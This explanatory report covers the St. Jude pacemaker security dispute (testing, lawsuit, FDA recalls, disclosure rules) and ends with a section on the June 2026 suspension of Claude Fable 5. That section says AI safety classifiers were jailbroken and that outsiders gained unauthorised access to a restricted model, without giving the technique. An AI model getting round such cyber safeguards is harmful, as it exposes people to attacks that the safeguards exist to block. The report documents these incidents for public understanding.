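Bishop Fox measured a range of 10 feet (about 3 metres) under controlled conditions, which matched neither side's figure. St. Jude had given 7 feet for a device inside a patient, though the conditions may not be comparable, and the Muddy Waters report had given roughly 50 feet. Livitt calculated that modified equipment could reach about 45 feet, and perhaps 100 feet with a different type of radio, but nobody had demonstrated an attack at 100 feet. Health Data Management's *St. Jude files defamation suit over pacemaker hack charge* reported the longer distances as findings, without saying they were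 calculations.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, was one of the four outside specialists. He writes in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical* that the team first watched MedSec send commands to an implant and used a clinic programmer to check that the implant had received them. They then repeated the demonstration themselves from several feet away, which took less than three hours including preparation. Green says they also confirmed the shocks with an electrical meter. Livitt is more cautious about the emergency shock in his report. The team had no suitable leads for measuring its voltage, so he relied on the programmer's log, which recorded a charge of more than 845 volts.

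Green's team also found that the attacks worked because of weak authentication. St. Jude's implants could not reliably verify that a treatment command came from a clinic's programmer, and they accepted such commands by radio from a distance. Many manufacturers first require someone to bring equipment within inches of the patient. In Green's view, St. Jude was relying on outsiders not working out how its system operated, which rarely succeeds. He also explains that the problem is hard because a doctor in an unfamiliar emergency room may need to control an implant immediately, and a complicated login could endanger the patient.

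Green was less alarmed than Muddy Waters about the likely consequences. He did not think an attack on an individual patient was very likely. He called the worst case, an attack on thousands of patients through St. Jude's network, "strictly hypothetical" because MedSec had not alleged any specific flaw that would allow it.

Michigan and Bishop Fox reached compatible results. Michigan showed that one piece of published evidence was bad, and Bishop Fox showed that serious flaws existed anyway. Some of Bishop Fox's most striking results concerned attacks that Muddy Waters had not emphasised in August. According to Crotti (2016), Muddy Waters publicised the shocks and the loss of treatment in videos in mid-October, the week before Livitt's report became public.

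Bishop Fox's funding is a reason for caution. The firm paid Green for his time and travel, though another specialist, Nick Selby, said in *Statement by Nick Selby on Bishop Fox / Muddy Waters Report* (2016) that he held no position on the companies or the outcome of the case. There is no sign that anyone on the team was dishonest, but defendants choose which expert reports to file, and they would have had no reason to file one that went against them. The results still deserve a lot of weight, because whether an implant obeys a command is much less open to interpretation than a screenshot.

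### Why withheld details made the dispute worse

In a statement quoted by The Chicago Maroon, Justine Bone of MedSec said the report had described "what our researchers had achieved but not how they did it". Withholding the method protected patients from copycat attacks, but it left outsiders to choose between the word of a short seller and that of the manufacturer. St. Jude could dismiss several claims as unsubstantiated because Muddy Waters had not published the proof.

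Bishop Fox's review partly solved the problem of checking security claims without publishing sensitive details, since a team can inspect everything in private and then publish its conclusions. Readers of the public version still had to trust Livitt, because he and the defendants had agreed to redact the more sensitive details. He offered to give those details to the court if ordered to.

Government agencies could have done the same job without being paid by either side. In a blog post quoted in SecurityWeek's *Muddy Waters, MedSec Respond to St. Jude Lawsuit*, Bone wrote that MedSec had given the details to the FDA and the Department of Homeland Security on publication and had invited both into its laboratory. She said MedSec had also invited the agencies to pass the details to St. Jude and had offered the company direct help, but heard nothing back except "public and legal accusations".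 St. Jude's statement to SecurityWeek for the story did not mention the offer. If Bone is right, St. Jude's August complaint that it had not seen a detailed account was much weaker by October.

Muddy Waters also became less restrained about publishing details as the dispute went on. Health Data Management reported that the October material included a technical video explaining how hackers could exploit the flaws, which Muddy Waters had previously declined to publish. The following week, Bone still said that the details had not become public. The video may have left out enough to make both descriptions defensible. A finder whom the vendor publicly accuses of lying has a strong incentive to publish more evidence, and some of that evidence may help attackers.

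### The lawsuit

St. Jude announced on 7 September 2016 that it had sued in federal court in Minnesota, although Bloomberg Law's *St. Jude Sues Muddy Waters Over Heart Device Allegations* (2016) dates the complaint to the day before. The defendants were Muddy Waters and MedSec companies, along with Carson Block, Bone, and Hemal Nayak, the cardiologist on MedSec's board. Nayak had written a letter on University of Chicago letterhead to accompany the report, and a later version added a note that it did not reflect the university's views.

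St. Jude accused the defendants of defamation, deceptive trade practices and conspiracy, and asked for their short-sale profits and punitive damages, according to Courthouse News (2016). It also sought an injunction. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2016), St. Jude's chief executive, Michael Rousseau, said the suit was meant to stop people who bypassed the established reporting channels from doing so again. A heart patient had also filed a class action against St. Jude soon after the report appeared.

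St. Jude's complaint overstated the Michigan result. According to Courthouse News, the company claimed that the university's researchers had debunked the crash video within 24 hours. Their published experiment dealt with the screenshot in the original report, and Fu had said he was not calling that report false.

Lawyers expected St. Jude to struggle to win its defamation suit, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawyers Say St. Jude’s Lawsuit Against Short-Seller Faces Steep Climb* (2016). They explained that a company suing for defamation must prove that the statements were false, and that a public figure must also prove malice. Mark Anfinson, a Minneapolis media lawyer, thought a medical device maker would almost certainly count as a public figure. Courts had recently sided with short sellers in similar cases. A San Francisco judge threw out the casino owner Steve Wynn's suit against the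 short seller James Chanos in 2015 and awarded Chanos more than $420,000 in legal fees. In 2012, a New York judge found that hedge funds' negative reports on a Canadian silver producer were protected opinion.

Still, the law does not protect every part of a short seller's report equally. Michael Asaro, a lawyer who specialises in white-collar and regulatory cases, said that even a wrong opinion can be protected if the writer holds it in good faith and presents the underlying facts fairly. The forecast that St. Jude would lose nearly half its revenue looks like an opinion, but the claim that an attack worked is a statement of fact that St. Jude could in principle prove false. Anfinson said Muddy Waters might not "get the benefit of the doubt" on malice, because it stood to profit if the shares fell.

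The defendants answered on 24 October. They argued that the First Amendment protected their statements and that an injunction would be a prior restraint, a court order that forbids speech in advance. They also filed Livitt's report, since St. Jude's case depended on their claims being false. The suit therefore put far more technical information about the flaws into the public record than the original report had. It also discouraged some discussion. Green says it was part of the reason he did not write about the tests sooner.

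Both sides asked the judge to postpone a pre-trial conference until late January 2017. That month the FDA confirmed that the devices had security flaws but advised that the benefits of the home transmitter outweighed the risks, as Fortune (2017) reported. Abbott completed its purchase of St. Jude the same month, inheriting the suit, and did not drop it.

### The settlement and the clause about regulators

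In May 2017, Muddy Waters tweeted a photo of one paragraph from Abbott's confidential settlement proposal. According to Star Tribune's *Muddy Waters takes to Twitter in latest dispute with Abbott Labs* (2017), the paragraph would have barred Muddy Waters from telling the FDA or Homeland Security about security flaws in Abbott's devices unless it was subpoenaed. Even then, it would have had to notify Abbott and wait 14 days before responding. Muddy Waters called this an attempt to gag it and other researchers.

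Abbott confirmed that the paragraph was genuine but said Muddy Waters had left out the next sentence, in which Abbott stated that it did "not seek to interfere with any inquiry from any government agency". Abbott spokesman Scott Stoffel said the company was only asking for advance notice, in line with recognised disclosure practice. Neither side would release the full proposal.

Abbott's explanation doesn't fit the paragraph well. Coordinated disclosure gives the vendor early notice, but it doesn't require a finder to keep a flaw from the regulator. The paragraph, as the Star Tribune described it, allowed no voluntary reports to the two agencies. The omitted sentence helps Abbott only a little, because it concerns inquiries an agency has already begun, and an agency can't inquire about a flaw it has never heard of. Other parts of the proposal may have softened the restriction, but Abbott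 didn't publish them, although it had an obvious reason to.

The suit was apparently still running in September 2017, according to Medtech Insight's *Despite US FDA Alert, Abbott-Muddy Waters Lawsuit Continues* (2017). The companies "quietly settled" in February 2018, as Medtech Insight's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices* reported around the time of further fixes that April. The terms did not become public, so outsiders do not know whether anyone paid damages or whether the restriction on talking to regulators survived in some form. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether St. Jude could prove defamation, or how far free-speech law protects a finder who profits if the vendor's share price falls.

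## The FDA's findings and the firmware recall of 2017

The FDA and the Department of Homeland Security examined MedSec's claims while the lawsuit was under way and confirmed that St. Jude's devices had serious security flaws. The company released fixes in stages over about 20 months. The day counts in the table start from 25 August 2016, when Muddy Waters published its report.

| Date | Days elapsed | Event |
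|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2017 | 137 | The FDA confirms flaws in the home transmitter, and St. Jude releases a patch |
| 12 April 2017 | 230 | The FDA sends Abbott a warning letter |
| 29 August 2017 | 369 | The FDA announces a firmware recall for pacemakers |
| 17 April 2018 | 600 | The FDA announces new firmware for defibrillators |

### January 2017: the home transmitter

The FDA confirmed in January that an attacker could alter a Merlin@home transmitter and use it to change the programming of a patient's implant, which might drain the battery or cause the wrong pacing or shocks. The finding contradicted St. Jude's denial and agreed with Bishop Fox's results. *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Identified in St. Jude Medical's Implantable Cardiac Devices* (Payne, 2017) reprinted the FDA's notice.

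The FDA still told patients to keep their transmitters on. It knew of no patients harmed by the flaws, and it judged that the health benefits of home monitoring outweighed the security risks. Home monitoring lets doctors check an implant more often, and patients may need fewer visits. The patch installed itself only on transmitters that were plugged in and connected to St. Jude's network, so a patient who had unplugged the transmitter, as the cardiologist on MedSec's board recommended in August, would have missed it.

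Homeland Security published a more technical advisory on the same day through ICS-CERT, a team whose work CISA later took over. A revised version, CISA's *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017), credits MedSec with finding the flaw. The transmitter and St. Jude's network did not verify each other's identity, so an outsider might intercept or influence their communications in a "man-in-the-middle" attack. ICS-CERT gave the flaw a CVSS score of 8.9, just below the critical range, partly because an attacker could exploit it over a network without being near the patient, but said an attack would take a high level of skill.

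This flaw came closer than MedSec's earlier claims to the network-wide attack that Matthew Green had considered hypothetical, but ICS-CERT did not describe any way of attacking many patients at once.

An outside security firm confirmed that the patch worked against this flaw. Fortune reported at the time that, according to ICS-CERT, St. Jude was still working on other security problems. The patch changed the transmitter but not the implants, which still had weak authentication.

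### April 2017: the warning letter

FDA investigators inspected St. Jude's site in Sylmar, California, from 7 to 17 February 2017. Two months later the agency sent Abbott, St. Jude's new owner, a list of violations of the manufacturing rules. Several concerned security, and one concerned St. Jude's response to a third-party report dated 25 August 2016, the day Muddy Waters published its findings.

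A device maker that learns of a possible defect must investigate the cause, choose a remedy, and confirm that the remedy works and does no damage. According to the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2017), St. Jude wrote a new risk assessment and released the transmitter patch outside this procedure. It began a pilot release on 7 December 2016, 104 days after the report, and a full release on 9 January 2017. It approved the formal investigation only on 7 February, the day the FDA inspection began. The company had therefore not confirmed that it had found the root cause or finished testing its patch.

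In its letter, the FDA criticised St. Jude for fixing what outsiders had pointed out without establishing why the flaw existed or how to prevent similar ones. The FDA cited the transmitter's network ports, which were supposed to open only to authorised connections. St. Jude had tested that the ports opened for an authorised connection, but its procedures did not require a test that they stayed closed to an unauthorised one. The FDA did not say that the patch itself, which it had reviewed in January, had failed.

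The most damaging part of the letter dealt with events before MedSec was founded. St. Jude had commissioned an outside security assessment of its defibrillators and related equipment, dated 2 April 2014. The assessors found that the company had not adequately controlled several risks, but St. Jude did not accurately carry these findings over into its own risk ratings, which came out as acceptable. The assessors also warned that attackers could exploit a universal unlock code built into the defibrillators. St. Jude regarded the code as a safety feature, because it let doctors communicate with an implant in an emergency, and did not also assess it as a hazard.

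St. Jude had received a private warning more than two years before the Muddy Waters report and had played it down. This supports Justine Bone's distrust of the company much better than the Homeland Security inquiry she cited in 2016. But a consultant cannot threaten to publish a client's flaws, as MedSec could have done, so the episode is a weak argument for giving the vendor no notice.

Reuters' *U.S. FDA warns Abbott Labs over heart device problems* (2017) reported that Abbott's shares fell 2% when the FDA's warning letter became public. The FDA had threatened seizures, court orders and fines if Abbott did not correct the violations promptly.

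### The battery defect and the deaths

The warning letter also covered a battery defect unrelated to hacking. Lithium deposits could form inside the batteries of certain defibrillators and cause a short circuit. Abbott's *Premature Battery Depletion* (2018) dates the affected devices from January 2010 to May 2015. The battery could then run down within a day to a few weeks, leaving the defibrillator unable to deliver a shock or pace the heart.

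The FDA reviewed 42 of St. Jude's reports on returned products from 2011 to 2014. It found that St. Jude had repeatedly recorded the cause of battery failure as undetermined even when its supplier had evidence of lithium deposits. In November 2014 the company told its managers and its medical advisory board that the deposits had caused no serious injury or death. By then it had examined a device from a patient whose death the FDA linked to the defect. St. Jude kept distributing devices with this type of battery until it began a recall in October 2016, and seven of the recalled defibrillators were still implanted later that month.

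Muddy Waters Research's *FDA Warning to Abbott on St. Jude Pacemakers and Defibrillators* links the defect to two deaths, neither of which involved a security flaw. The FDA describes one of them in its letter and calls it the first.

The security flaws and the battery problem are easy to confuse because a cyberattack could also drain a battery and Abbott later addressed both in one firmware update. When the FDA announced that update in April 2018, it called them "two separate issues" and repeated that it knew of no patient harm from the security flaws, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Battery cybersecurity alert firmware updates for certain Abbott (St. Jude Medical) ICD* (2018).

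### August 2017: a recall that removed nothing

The FDA approved new pacemaker firmware on 23 August 2017 and announced it six days later. CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reprints the announcement. The FDA had now confirmed flaws in the pacemakers themselves that could let someone with commercially available equipment access a patient's pacemaker and change its programming, which could drain the battery or pace the heart wrongly. The new firmware would make a pacemaker require authorisation from any device that tried to communicate with it.

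About 465,000 pacemakers in the United States needed the update. The FDA called it a recall because the agency's definition includes corrections to devices, but no patient had to have a pacemaker removed. A clinician held a wand over the implant for about three minutes while the programmer loaded the new firmware. The pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute during the update, then returned to its earlier settings. Every patient had to be there in person for the update, whereas an AI company can change a model on its own servers overnight.

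Both the FDA and Abbott advised against replacing the devices. Replacement requires surgery, which carries its own risks, whereas the update addressed the same flaws in a few minutes. In 2019, the FDA announced that 11 models of Medtronic insulin pump had flaws that no update could fix, and patients had to wait for replacements (Menon, 2026, *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*). These pumps are worn outside the body, so replacing them doesn't require surgery.

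The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by danger, with Class 1 the most serious. *Class 2 Device Recall Accent family of pacemakers* (2018), an FDA database entry for one small group of the affected models, lists the recall as Class 2. The FDA closed the entry in July 2020.

Muddy Waters had correctly forecast a recall, and the one in August included resynchronisation pacemakers, as the firm had assumed. Its two-year estimate for repairs was not far from the 600 days that passed before the defibrillators got new firmware. But sales did not have to stop in the meantime, because Abbott began making pacemakers with the new firmware already installed.

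Abbott (2017) described the firmware as "planned updates" and part of its "ongoing commitment to continuously improve patient care". ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found* called the reason for the update unclear, since Abbott said it was scheduled and the FDA did not name the source of its information. Homeland Security, however, again credited MedSec.

### The three flaws and their scores

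Homeland Security listed three flaws in the pacemakers. The scores below come from CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017).

| Flaw class | Possible result | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| Improper authentication | A nearby attacker could send the pacemaker commands | 7.5 (high) |
| Improper restriction of power consumption | A nearby attacker could shorten the battery's life | 5.3 (medium) |
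| Missing encryption of sensitive data | Someone could read patient information sent by radio | 3.1 (low) |

The encryption flaw affected only the Accent and Anthem models. All three flaws got the same ratings for how an attack would work, so their scores differ only because of the consequences. Each attack was complex and required the attacker to be within radio range, but it needed no password and no mistake by the patient. The authentication flaw could expose data, alter the device's behaviour and stop it from working, and it got the highest rating for each. The power flaw could only stop the device from working, and the encryption flaw could only expose a limited amount of data.

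The flaw that could stop a patient's pacemaker scored 7.5, but the base score in this version of CVSS has no category for injury or death. Disabling a pacemaker counts the same as disabling any other device. The transmitter flaw scored higher, at 8.9, though exploiting it would give an attacker less direct access to the pacemaker. Doctors could not use the scores alone to decide whether a patient needed the update.

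### Weighing the update against the risk of an attack

Doctors had to compare a small known risk with an unknown one. Abbott's letter to doctors, *Important Cybersecurity Advisory* (2017), gave malfunction rates from the company's previous firmware updates. The following numbers apply those rates to all 465,000 US pacemakers.

| Malfunction | Rate | Expected cases in 465,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
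| Pacemaker reverts to the old firmware | 0.161% | about 749 |
| Pacemaker loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | about 107 |
| Pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | about 14 |

Reverting to the old firmware leaves the patient no worse off than before, apart from the wasted visit. Lost settings matter more, but a clinician can re-enter them if they were printed or saved beforehand, as the FDA advised. The 14 complete failures are the main danger.

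If a complete failure is exactly as dangerous as a successful attack, the update is worth installing when it prevents attacks on more than about 1 in 33,000 patients, or 14 across the whole group, over the remaining life of their pacemakers.

The threshold should probably be lower than this, because a pacemaker that fails during an update fails in front of a clinician, while an attack could happen anywhere. If only one in ten complete failures caused serious harm, the update would be worthwhile as long as it prevented an attack on more than 1 in 330,000 patients.

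Steven Zweibel, who directed the treatment of heart-rhythm disorders at Hartford Hospital in Connecticut, thought the risk of an attack was far below either figure. His hospital did not recommend the update, although he said it would reconsider if evidence showed a greater risk of hacking. In Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*, he described the update harming a patient whose chance of being hacked was "one-in-a-billion". At those odds, a complete failure during the update would be 30,000 times as likely as an attack. He was presumably using a figure of speech, since nobody had measured the risk.

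The absence of known attacks gives his view some support. If attacks were independent of one another and doctors would always notice them, finding none among 465,000 patients would suggest a past risk below about 1 in 155,000. But doctors could have missed attacks, because most connected medical devices did not keep the activity logs that would reveal tampering (Woods, Coravos and Corman, 2019, *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices*). Attacks also might not be independent, since someone who built a working one could use it on many patients. The past risk may also understate the later risk, because the flaws were better known after August 2016.

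The risks were hardest to weigh for patients who depend on a pacemaker for nearly every heartbeat, because they had the most to lose from both an attack and a failed update. Abbott and the FDA suggested updating these patients' pacemakers in a facility that could quickly provide temporary pacing and a new pacemaker. They advised other patients to discuss the update at their next regular visit and decide based on their circumstances, the age of the device and their wishes. Neither Abbott nor the FDA asked patients to come in early, which suggests that they did not expect attacks soon.

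### April 2018: the defibrillators

Defibrillator patients waited another 231 days for a firmware fix. SecurityWeek reported in August 2017 that defibrillators were "not affected". The recall did not cover them, but they had the same flaws. Bishop Fox had sent commands to a St. Jude defibrillator in 2016. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories Defibrillator* (2018) lists the same authentication and power flaws as in the pacemakers, with the same CVE numbers and scores. The FDA confirmed that an attacker could cause inappropriate pacing and shocks.

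The new firmware also added an alert for the battery defect, making the device vibrate if its battery was running down too fast. For patients with an affected battery, the update reduced a danger that had already killed someone, so the case for installing it was much stronger. The FDA and Abbott now recommended the update to all eligible patients, whereas in 2017 they had left more to the doctor's judgement. They still advised against replacing devices as a precaution, but Abbott told doctors to replace a defibrillator immediately if the battery alert went off.

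The defibrillator could not deliver shocks during the three-minute update, so Abbott told doctors to keep an external defibrillator at hand.

Two older device families, Current and Promote, could not take the new firmware. Doctors could permanently switch off the radio in these devices, which would block radio attacks but also end radio monitoring at home. Abbott advised against this for most patients because studies had associated home monitoring with better survival. Its *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2018) cited two conference presentations for that claim and acknowledged that both were retrospective and had limitations. Patients who are well enough to keep up with home monitoring may also live longer for other reasons. Even so, a modest medical benefit could easily outweigh the risk of an attack that nobody had recorded.

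### What happened when doctors installed the updates

In 2018, Leslie Saxon and colleagues studied the decision about whether to install the pacemaker update. Woods and colleagues report that 25% of the patients had the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. They treat this as a success because a software update was cheaper, faster and safer than surgery, but three-quarters of the patients left that visit with the flaws still in place. Joshua Corman, one of Woods's two co-authors, had criticised MedSec's trade in 2016.

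In its April 2018 notice, Abbott reported that about 0.62% of pacemakers had failed to complete the update and stayed in backup mode until its technical staff helped. The staff resolved every case, but the failure rate was nearly four times the 0.161% Abbott had predicted. At the reported rate, 465,000 updates would produce about 2,900 such cases. Another 0.14% of patients complained of discomfort while the pacemaker was in backup mode. Abbott had received no reports of serious harm.

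By November 2019, doctors around the world had updated about 406,000 Abbott pacemakers and defibrillators. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) estimated that about 25% of the company's active devices had received the firmware. Some of the other 75% did not need it, because newer devices came with the protection installed. But two years after the recall, many patients evidently still had the old firmware. Doctors and patients could decline the update, so some of these cases were deliberate choices, while others were probably due to missed appointments or lack of interest.

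Abbott put the overall complication rate at 0.032%, or about 130 cases. Most were temporary discomfort, but about 16 patients needed further surgery, and roughly one suffered what Abbott classed as major harm, such as fainting. Abbott attributed the surgery on defibrillators to an existing hardware fault and said that new programmer software would prevent it. These figures come from the manufacturer and are not entirely consistent. The total complication rate for pacemakers in 2019, 0.050%, is lower than the rate of discomfort alone in the 2018 notice, possibly because Abbott changed what it counted.

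The updates therefore did more known harm than the flaws, which had still caused none. This does not make the updates a mistake, because they were meant to prevent future attacks, but it supports the FDA's decision not to rush patients into clinics. A more alarming announcement might have led doctors to perform many updates without backup equipment nearby, or to replace devices that needed only new firmware.

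### How patients react to news of a flaw

When MedSec disclosed the flaws publicly, Kevin Fu worried that the news would alarm patients unnecessarily. In *Beyond Clinical Risk*, Thompson, Sweet and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to such news. They asked 2,666 US adults to imagine needing a pacemaker and to choose between a connected model, which a doctor could monitor remotely, and an unconnected model, which was harder to hack but might let a medical problem go unnoticed. About 66% preferred the connected model.

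The researchers then asked all participants to imagine that they had received the connected pacemaker and that someone had discovered a security flaw in it. They could have its internet connection disabled at a short, free appointment without surgery, but would lose remote monitoring. Participants were almost evenly split, with 44.9% likely to disconnect it and 44.5% unlikely to.

Among people who read that a hacker might physically hurt them, 52.7% were likely to disconnect, compared with 31.2% of those who read that a hacker might steal their data. When the stated risk of an attack rose from low to high after the discovery, 52.1% were likely to disconnect, compared with 33.9% when it stayed low.

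People mostly stuck to their first preference. Of those who had wanted the unconnected pacemaker, 82.1% were likely to disconnect, while 61.4% of those who had wanted the connected one were unlikely to disconnect. Whether the news came from a doctor, the FDA or the manufacturer made no clear difference to this decision.

Some participants received a longer notice, modelled on real letters, that explained what an attack could do to them and how they could protect themselves. Longer notices did not clearly change how many people would disconnect, but they slightly affected confidence in the security information. The share with at least moderate confidence rose from 83.6% to 84.9% after a long notice from the FDA, and fell from 87.5% to 84.2% after a short one from a doctor. When the risk had been uncertain all along, a long notice from the manufacturer reduced people's confidence in the medical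 information too.

These results suggest that Fu was right to worry. Half of the people who heard of a physical danger said they would give up monitoring, the step the FDA had urged St. Jude's patients not to take. The results also give regulators a reason to state how likely an attack is, as well as how bad it could be. They don't support publishing technical details, because the longer notices described consequences and precautions and did not explain how to carry out an attack.

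The participants answered an online survey, however, and only 6% had ever been prescribed a medical device. A person with a real heart condition may decide differently after talking to a doctor, and people who trusted their doctors more were less inclined to disconnect. The researchers also used long notices only when the danger was physical, so the findings may not apply to flaws that expose data.

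### The rules on disclosure for device makers

The FDA finalised its guidance on the security of devices already in use in December 2016, four months after the Muddy Waters report. It had published a draft that January, so the guidance was not a reaction to MedSec. The guidance recommends that manufacturers adopt a coordinated disclosure policy. It is not binding, but the FDA offered manufacturers an incentive to follow it.

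Manufacturers normally have to report a correction to the FDA if they make it to reduce a risk to health. The agency said it did not intend to enforce this for a dangerous security flaw that had caused no known serious harm or death, if the manufacturer met three conditions. It had to inform its customers within 30 days of learning about the flaw, distribute a fix within 60 days, and take part in an organisation that shares information about threats. St. Jude's transmitter patch took 137 days and the pacemaker firmware 369, which shows how much longer a fix for an implant can take than the FDA hoped. The comparison is a little unfair, because the guidance was not final when St. Jude learned of the flaws and the 60 days were a condition for lighter treatment, not a general deadline.

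Woods and colleagues describe a case in which coordinated disclosure worked well. Jay Radcliffe, of the security firm Rapid7, found a flaw in an insulin pump made by Johnson & Johnson's Animas business. The company had recently drafted a disclosure policy inviting such reports. It worked with Radcliffe to investigate the flaw and decide how to tell patients and doctors, concluded that the safety risk was low, and kept the FDA informed. By early 2019, nearly 20 companies had published programmes for receiving reports. Woods and colleagues had campaigned for such programmes, and one successful case doesn't show that most reports went this well.

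The FDA also began to warn the public about security flaws more often. Menon counted 18 such FDA communications between June 2013 and January 2025, and only two of them came before the St. Jude notice of January 2017. She classed 17 of the 18 as involving high-severity flaws. The FDA had confirmed no injuries or deaths in any of these cases. The increase may partly reflect the growing number of connected devices and of people testing them, so it doesn't prove that the St. Jude affair changed the FDA's behaviour.

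Congress turned part of the guidance into law in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, which added section 524B to the main US statute on food, drugs and medical devices. The section applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company seeking permission to sell one must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the device goes on sale, including coordinated disclosure. It must also list the device's software components and be able to supply security updates, with faster ones for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks.

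The duties in Section 524B took effect in March 2023 and apply when a company submits a device for review, so they do not cover older implants that stay in patients for years. They also apply only to manufacturers. The section does not require someone who finds a flaw to contact the manufacturer before publishing, or prohibit them from trading on the flaw first.

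## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a new AI model, Claude Fable 5, after researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak. The government used export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first use of such controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

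| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
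| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic says only the most skilled human experts can match the model at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work under Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for everyone else and had classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

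Nobody involved could have expected those safeguards to be perfect. US and British government testers, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking them before the launch. Anthropic said none of them found a universal jailbreak, but they did find narrower ones. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, Anthropic disclosed at launch that the UK's AISI had jailbroken Fable 5 within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer, multi-step tasks. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had also informed the US government about the release date several times without hearing an objection.

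### How Amazon's report reached the government

Amazon had little obvious reason to harm Anthropic. It had invested at least $13 billion in the company since 2023, and it was one of the first Glasswing partners.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while testing the newly released model, and Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic". On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about an unrelated subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Anthropic's Mythos models because of the danger of cyberattacks on the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

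Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes the warning look less accidental. Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a written report, and at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, though it is unclear what those companies said. Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak. It is also unclear whether Amazon ran its tests unprompted, since a source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

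Anthropic therefore probably heard about the jailbreak before the government did, but not long before. No account dates Amazon's notice, and Fortune's Jeremy Kahn (2026) wrote on 15 June that it was still unclear when Amazon first made contact. Fable 5 had been public for two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent. If the researchers started after the launch, Anthropic had at most two days' warning, about as long as CISA gives a vendor just to acknowledge a report.

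Anthropic had the report by the evening of 12 June, when it said in a statement that it had reviewed what it believed to be the same document. It had also asked an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, to assess the report. Moussouris runs Luta Security and has advised the government on cybersecurity. An unnamed source suggested to Axios that choosing her helped provoke the export controls, because the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". If so, Anthropic must have shared the report with her before the order arrived.

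Amazon did not publish the technique. Moussouris described it in a blog post a few days later, after Anthropic had taken Fable 5 offline, so nobody could try it on that model. This was an unusual end to an embargo, because a reviewer chosen by the vendor released the details before a fix existed.

### The order of 12 June

Officials and Anthropic give different accounts of that Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

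Lutnick's letter required government approval before Anthropic could offer either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered many of Anthropic's employees. Because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for all customers.

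The export control was a strange remedy for a jailbreak because, applied as written, it would have cut off foreign hospitals and security teams while leaving Fable 5 available to every American user, including criminals who knew the technique. It removed the danger only because Anthropic could not apply it that way. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the organisation LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that were not designed for AI systems the public uses over the internet.

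### What the government said

According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security but did not explain the specific concern. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave a fuller explanation in a social media post quoted by the Miami Herald. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with a jailbreak. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or remove the model, and "Dario refused". Sacks said the administration had issued the order reluctantly and wanted Fable 5 back on the market once Anthropic had dealt with the problem.

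Other officials told Politico that the order was a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the jailbreak or paused access.

Officials told Axios that they singled out Anthropic because no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos. On this view, even a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards is alarming because the model behind them is more dangerous than any competitor's. Semafor also reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

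The administration had other disputes with Anthropic. Earlier in the year it had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the order. According to Tom's Hardware, outsiders had gained unauthorised access to a restricted Mythos model in April. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic then added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that officials had approved for Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and so before anyone had reported a jailbreak.

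### What Anthropic said

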